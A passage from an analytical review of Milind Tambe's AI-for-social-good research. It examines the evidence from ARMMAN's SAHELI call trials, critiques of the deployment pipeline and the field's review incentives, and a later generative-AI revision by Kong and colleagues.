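More listening is useful only if it helps mothers and babies. Earlier evaluations found that mMitra's messages improved infant care, but those evaluations did not test whether SAHELI's calls led to better health behaviour.

The first attempt to find out was inconclusive. Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, ran a trial with 60,464 women and later surveyed some of those with little schooling, low incomes or no phone of their own. Calls increased listening by an average of 7.4 seconds per message over the next 12 messages. But the combined survey score was not significantly higher (p = 0.13), even though the main analysis favoured finding an effect by keeping only the called women whose listening had risen, and their matches. The differences were smaller among all the women surveyed. The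 researchers blamed small samples and noisy answers, and planned a new study with clearer questions.

The new study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025), involved 34,453 women who had registered between October and December 2023. The researchers randomly split each month's cohort into a treatment group, in which SAHELI chose whom to call, and a control group that got no service calls. They also ran the algorithm on the control group to find the women it would have chosen. Interviewers then surveyed 701 women from the treatment group and 850 from the control group, without knowing which group each woman was in.

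The table shows some of the results for the first two cohorts, as percentages.

| Survey answer | Control | Treatment | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking calcium after delivery | 24.4 | 30.6 | 0.041 |
| Taking iron after delivery | 23.4 | 28.3 | 0.098 |
| Baby weighed 2.5 or more at birth | 76.6 | 83.6 | 0.008 |
| Took the recommended calcium in pregnancy | 83.6 | 83.4 | 0.99 |
| Took the recommended iron in pregnancy | 83.6 | 82.7 | 0.78 |
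| Could name the pill for strong bones | 49.4 | 49.7 | 0.98 |
| Heard mMitra messages regularly | 71.3 | 72.8 | 0.66 |

Dasgupta and colleagues present the first three results as statistically significant, though the iron result misses the usual threshold. There was no significant difference on most other questions, or in the third cohort, which the researchers attribute to its women listening more even without calls. That explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and the cohort contained more than a third of the women.

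The birth-weight result is hard to interpret. The researchers treat it as a sign that mothers knew an important fact about their babies, but about 99 per cent of both groups said they knew the weight. Answers of 2.5 (presumably kilograms) or more earned a point, so a mother who correctly reported a lower weight would apparently not get one. The treatment group may therefore have had fewer small babies. The calls could have caused this, but the two groups took supplements about equally during pregnancy, so the groups may instead have differed from the start.

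The main text of the paper describes no correction for multiple comparisons. It gives results for 22 questions, and two of those results have p-values below 0.05. If the calls had no effect and the answers were independent, there would be about a 30 per cent chance of getting at least two such results. None of the results has a p-value below about 0.002, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

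Another problem is that the researchers included treated women in the survey only if they had answered the service call, which removed 1,026 of the 4,495 whom SAHELI had chosen. They could not remove the women in the control group who would not have answered, because nobody had made service calls to that group. Women who answer such calls may be more interested in health advice or have easier access to a phone. Both groups had to answer the survey call, which probably reduces this bias but does not eliminate it.

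To make the groups more comparable, Dasgupta and colleagues matched each treated woman with a control woman from the same cohort who had a similar Whittle index. They had matched women on hand-picked features in 2024, and they give three reasons for the change. The index already combines the relevant information on background and listening. It also determines who gets a call, so women with similar indices were about equally likely to be chosen. Earlier statistical work had also shown that comparing the women an index selects in both groups is a valid way to evaluate such a policy. These are good reasons to compare women whom the algorithm would treat alike, but women with similar indices may not be equally likely to answer the phone or take calcium.

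Even without these problems, the study could not separate the effect of AI targeting from the effect of the calls. The control group got no calls, so any gain might have been just as large if health workers had chosen women at random. Dasgupta and colleagues answer that earlier trials had compared ways of choosing whom to call, but those trials measured only listening. It is also unclear whether the messages caused any gain, because a conversation with a health worker could have encouraged a mother to take her tablets even if she never listened to another recording.

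The study is therefore weak evidence that the calls improved health behaviour, and it does not show that SAHELI's choices did. In their public account, Tambe and Taneja report the gains as 22 per cent for iron, 28 per cent for calcium and nearly 9 per cent for birth weight. They do not mention the questions that showed no significant difference or the third cohort.

### ARMMAN since summer 2025

It is unclear whether SAHELI is still in use. In their 2026 summary, Verma and colleagues describe its deployment in the past tense but do not say why the project ended or how ARMMAN now decides whom to call. mMitra has continued and expanded to five hospitals in Pune, according to ARMMAN's *Q4 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026).

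Much of the newer work concerns Kilkari, a far larger programme of recorded messages that ARMMAN runs with India's health ministry. In early 2025, Dasgupta, Maniyar and colleagues tested an algorithm that learns when each woman is likely to answer (*Learning to Call*, 2025). Women answered 46.3 per cent of the calls it scheduled, compared with 44.8 per cent of calls made at random times (p = 0.0006). ARMMAN has since been exploring nationwide use of AI in Kilkari.

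The charity is also giving women more ways to ask questions. It has launched a WhatsApp version of Kilkari in four states, and ARMMAN's *Q3 2025 2026 Impact Report* (2026) counts nearly 24,000 messages from more than 13,500 women. According to ARMMAN's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-powered Chatbot Launched to Provide 24/7 Health Support to Women*, more than 1,300 women in Mumbai have used a chatbot that answers health questions in Hindi and Marathi. ARMMAN built the chatbot with ARTPARK, a centre at the Indian Institute of Science.

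## How others have used and criticised the framework

Most of the documented use of the pipeline is in Tambe's own talks and teaching. He presented the four stages as a main lesson in the ARC Centre talk and again in slides dated September 2022. He teaches a graduate course, AI for Social Impact, at Harvard. Harvard University's *Schedule* for one year lists the 2020 article as optional reading, and the university's *Fall 2022 Lectures* lists it among the readings for the first class. The course has its own textbook, by Tambe, Fang and Bryan Wilder, and still included projects with non-profits in spring 2026.

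Tambe seems to have criticised benchmarks in class, though the 2020 article does not mention them. In Harvard University's *Key takeaways*, a collection of students' comments, one student remembers him saying that the measure of a project's success is its actual social impact, not its performance on benchmarks. The student called this "a fairly radical idea".

The tracks for social impact papers at AI conferences are weaker evidence of the article's influence. AAAI already had one when Perrault and colleagues wrote the article, which cites the track's 2019 and 2020 calls for papers. According to those calls, such work takes extra effort because data can be costly to collect, modelling may require domain experts, and field studies are slow. The article makes the same points, so the track may have influenced the article.

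Aparna Taneja, a colleague of Tambe's who worked on SAHELI, co-wrote the 2025 call for the track at IJCAI, another large AI conference. In his 2022 slides, Tambe asked for a track at KDD, a data-mining conference. Majumdar and colleagues list KDD among the conferences that now have one, though Tambe's request may not have been the reason.

The field as a whole has also grown. Majumdar and colleagues cite a McKinsey report that counted 170 projects in 2018 and over 600 in 2023. This growth began before the article came out, and the count does not show which methods the projects used. Citations do not show whether researchers followed the article's four stages either, since they can cite it for its definition or as background.

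### Novelty, deployment and standards of evidence

Wilder, who helped to build the group's systems and co-authored the HIV and tuberculosis work reported in the 2020 article, published one of the most detailed critiques with Angela Zhou in October 2025. They argued that the field defines impact too narrowly and tests it too loosely. They criticise a widely shared picture of the ideal project, in which researchers learn what a partner needs, invent a new method to meet that need and then deploy it. They cite the textbook and the Harvard course but not the 2020 article.

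They find this ideal in the conferences' review criteria. AAAI's track favours papers that are methodologically new and either deployed or close to it. IJCAI's criteria include a contribution to the state of the art, collaboration with partners and the prospect of deployment. A paper can get in without meeting every criterion, but one that meets them all is most likely to score well. Researchers therefore have a reason to steer a partner towards a problem that needs a new algorithm, even if a standard tool would help the partner more.

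Wilder and Zhou give no cases of this, but Majumdar and colleagues do. One researcher they interviewed used to "smuggle" fieldwork into conventional papers by presenting it as an application of a new method, and put effort into improvements that "were not that useful". One of the paper's own authors admits adding trivial theorems to satisfy reviewers.

Wilder and Zhou want the field to credit two other kinds of work. One is helping a partner use existing tools and studying what happens, including whether better predictions lead to better outcomes. The other is developing methods or analyses that change what practitioners do, even if the researchers never deploy anything. Tambe's 2022 slides contain a good example of the second kind, from work that Wilder led on COVID-19. In simulations, frequent testing with fast results mattered more than the sensitivity of each test, and epidemiologists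 used this finding to lobby US health agencies. The researchers had no system to field-test, but their work may have affected more people than most deployments do.

They also want researchers to compare complex models with very simple ones, such as a prediction from a single variable. In the early ARMMAN work, for example, a rule based only on a woman's first month of listening did nearly as well as the trained model. The simple rule might be the better choice for an organisation with no machine learning staff because it is much easier to maintain.

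Their standards for deployments depend on the type of test:

- **Pilots** show whether a system is feasible, whether people accept it and what goes wrong. They are usually too small and too loosely planned to show that it works. By this standard, the HEALER pilot could show that social workers were able to use the algorithm, but not that it increased HIV testing.
- **Randomised trials** need a public plan, registered in advance, and enough participants to detect a plausible effect. Researchers should also justify the outcome they measure. Wilder and Zhou's example of a doubtful outcome is engagement with health messages, which is what most of the SAHELI trials measured.
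- **Before-after comparisons** need an estimate of what would have happened without the system. The simplest way to get one is to extend the earlier trend.

To see why the trend matters, suppose a charity reaches 40, 50 and 60 people in the three months before it adopts a system, and 65 in the month after. That is more than the earlier monthly average of 50, which looks like a success. But if the earlier trend had continued, the charity would have reached 70 people, so the system may have done harm.

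Tambe's slides report that rangers in Cambodia's Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary found 101 snares a month in 2018 and 521 a month in 2019, after they began using PAWS. PAWS may well have helped, but poachers may also have set more snares, or rangers may have walked further. The slides don't include the earlier trend or how much the rangers patrolled.

Trials of systems like SAHELI are also difficult because an algorithm that shares out a limited number of calls affects everyone in the programme. Ideally, researchers would randomise whole programmes, but they cannot do so with only one partner organisation. Wilder and Zhou point to statistical methods that use a single population to estimate the effect on the people an algorithm selects. Tambe and Taneja helped to develop one of these methods.

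Wilder and Zhou answer five objections to their position. Some people would leave this work to departments and journals in the fields of application, but Wilder and Zhou reply that machine learning would then lose problems that help it advance. Others would split the work into machine learning for health, for ecology and so on, but Wilder and Zhou fear that lessons from one field would then not reach the others. Others would review these papers like any others, because readers might look down on a separate track, but Wilder and Zhou think different contributions need different criteria. They also argue that the impact statements many conferences require are not enough, because a concern for impact should shape a project from the start.

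The last objection is that early-career researchers may do best to choose projects that are both new and deployable, since those bring the most recognition. Wilder and Zhou reply that researchers who advertise the high stakes of their work have a duty to the people affected, even when fulfilling it does not help their careers. They add that the field should change what it rewards.

They do not discuss perhaps the strongest objection, that crediting undeployed methods with "strongly plausible" impact could produce more papers that help nobody. Reviewers can check whether an organisation uses a system, but judging whether one might use it later is much harder. Most of the literature already stops short of deployment, and a looser standard could make that problem worse.

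In their 2020 article, Tambe and his colleagues agree with Wilder and Zhou on some points, such as the need for different review criteria. But they mainly want reviewers to allow for the extra work, whereas Wilder and Zhou also want reviewers to demand better evidence.

### What researchers say stops deployment

Majumdar and colleagues presented the latest version of their study in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They had interviewed 26 researchers about 33 projects and added five projects of their own. Amulya Yadav, a co-author, helped create HEALER, so this study also comes partly from people who have worked with Tambe.

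Many of the obstacles they describe have little to do with algorithms. A doctoral student may spend months on engineering without producing a paper while others publish three a year. Partners suspect that researchers will "get a paper, and then you're gone". One team spent about half a year finding out what data its partner had before learning that the partner had never collected what the project needed.

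Even systems that work can be hard to fund and maintain. One interviewee had worked on HIV prevention at drop-in centres, where a social work research team supplied the labour using its own funding. The centres would have liked to continue the programme but could not have provided it themselves. Another interviewee gave wildlife organisations grants to hire people to maintain a system, and it still did not work. Students cannot do this work for long because they have their own research and eventually graduate.

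Partners may also disagree among themselves about what they need. One researcher visited a wildlife organisation where a senior official was enthusiastic about AI, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns because the poachers were better armed.

This story partly supports the 2020 article, because the researcher learned what the rangers thought by going into the field. But the pipeline has no step for deciding that a problem does not need AI. Immersion leads to a predictive model, and a disappointing field test leads to another round of design. Researchers who take immersion seriously need to be able to stop after the first stage, which is hard when they have a grant to spend and need to publish.

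Majumdar and colleagues complain that three other frameworks for this kind of research "abstract away from the lived realities of field deployment", but they discuss the pipeline separately, as work to build on. The complaint would be only partly fair to the 2020 article, which describes absent peer leaders, interrupted patrols and the weeks that social workers spent mapping friendships. It gives much less detail on who pays for a system and who maintains it after the researchers leave.

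In summarising the article, they also mistakenly say that it uses examples from flood prediction and maternal health to show how the pipeline keeps prototypes from failing. Neither example is in the article, though Tambe's group later worked on maternal health with ARMMAN.

The study is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but it cannot show how common each one is or which matters most. The interviewees had all published in the field, and most were based in richer countries. They also described their partners' difficulties second-hand.

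### Who decides what the problem is

In 2023, Lin, Karusala and colleagues interviewed 16 people from partner charities, international organisations and government bodies about 14 projects. They report in *Come to us first* (2024) that only two of the projects had reached deployment, although many of the organisations had expected a working product. The study cites the 2020 article twice as background but does not discuss the pipeline.

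The interviewees often blamed funding. One organisation submitted several ideas to a technology company, which chose one that was not the organisation's priority and paid for three months of student help. The team built a model and published a paper, but nobody used the model. Partners also did a lot of unseen work. One interviewee measured grass at about a thousand points to provide training data. Another suspected overfitting (fitting a model too closely to its training data) when a student team reported over 90 per cent accuracy.

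The title comes from an interviewee who wanted researchers to ask what an organisation needs before choosing a tool. Lin and colleagues argue that partners should help lead projects from the beginning, and note that this happened in both deployed projects, a chatbot for farmers and a system for detecting election misinformation that used a simple linear regression.

Partner organisations had initiated seven of the 14 projects, including both that reached deployment. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, because the difference between two out of seven and none out of seven could easily be chance, and some of the projects were still running. The case for shared leadership also rests on a partner's claim to decide what happens to its own staff and the people it serves.

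The immersion stage partly meets this demand. But in the 2020 article the researchers still select the projects, and the lesson on partnership is about working with other academics. By 2022 Tambe had made partnership with communities, non-profits and governments a separate lesson. In his slides he also warns against "helicopter science", in which researchers fly in, take what they need and leave.

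Members of Tambe's group had by then gone further. Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Envisioning Communities* that communities should define social good for themselves, and that projects should be judged by whether they give people more opportunities to do and be what they value. Elizabeth Bondi and Lily Xu had worked on the group's conservation projects, and their co-author Jackson Killian had worked on tuberculosis.

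Ben Green, who studies the social effects of data science, raised a more basic objection in December 2019 at a NeurIPS workshop on AI for social good that Fang helped to organise. In *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019), he argued that computer scientists rely on vague ideas of what is good and rarely consider what kind of social change their work produces. He compared them to a greedy algorithm, which takes the step that looks best at the moment and so can miss the best overall result. In his abstract, he criticises the field in general and does not mention the pipeline, whose preprint appeared the same month. He later argued in *Data Science as Political Action* (2022) that trying to stay out of politics is itself a conservative political stance.

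The objection applies to some of the group's projects more than others. On the Los Angeles rail system, the researchers counted catching more fare evaders as a success. Someone who thinks fares are too high for poor passengers might count it as a harm, and no field test could settle that disagreement. With ARMMAN, hardly anyone would dispute that mothers should get health advice. It would be better still if they had good clinics nearby, but a pregnant woman cannot wait for the health system to improve. Small reforms are worth making as long as they do not replace or delay larger ones.

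AI projects and staffing sometimes compete for the same money. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, ask whether society gains more when a care provider streamlines its decisions or when it wins a grant for five more social workers. They also write that continued deployment is "not the only gold standard", because a project can improve how people deal with a problem even if they stop using the AI. This qualifies the case for deployment, which Fang was helping to make at about the same time.

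### The generative AI revision

Tambe and three colleagues have since offered their own account of why projects stall. In a paper dated December 2025, Kong and colleagues describe a "deployment bottleneck" made up of three gaps:

- **Data:** researchers often cannot observe what they need to know, such as who is friends with whom.
- **Planning:** there may be too many possible plans to compare, and conditions change. Choosing five of a park's 50 regions to patrol, for example, can be done in 2,118,760 ways.
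- **Alignment with people:** a plan that is mathematically optimal is of little use if it ignores what staff know or what they can actually do.

This adds to the four stages without replacing them. The third gap is the biggest change from the 2020 article, because it makes staff's changing priorities a research problem. The gaps do not include funding, maintenance or academic incentives, although both interview studies found that these stop projects.

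To address the third gap, Kong and colleagues propose agents based on large language models. A health official would describe a priority in ordinary words, and the agent would translate it into a goal or a limit for the planning algorithm. The agent would then run simulations and revise its translation, and the official would choose among several plans. This could make it much easier to adjust a system without help from its designers.

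One of the paper's own examples shows why the translation needs careful checking. To favour women with little schooling, the formula adds 3 points to the score of any woman in the two lowest education groups. Read literally, this would not change whom a health worker calls, because each of those women gets the 3 points whether or not she is called. The bonus would have to depend on her listening. The formula may only be shorthand, but a health official could easily miss such an error.

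For the other two gaps, Kong and colleagues propose diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic examples of their training data. Besides producing artificial friendship networks, such a model could score every region of a park by priority, so that a planner could pick the top few without comparing millions of combinations. It could also generate many plausible versions of a park, so that researchers could look for patrol plans that work in most of them. A model trained on one park could also be adapted to another, which would then need less new data.

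Only the planning work in Ethiopia has reached the field. The health ministry there is upgrading rural health posts, and the group built two tools to help decide which to upgrade. One uses a language model to incorporate experts' advice. Kong and colleagues mention deployments in regions such as Afar and Somali, but they do not say which tool planners used there or compare the resulting plans with the ministry's usual ones. AIhub reported in 2024 that the group was adding a language model to the type of algorithm behind SAHELI, so that a charity could type in its preferences. Kong and colleagues report no field test of that system and no field results for their proposed uses of diffusion models.
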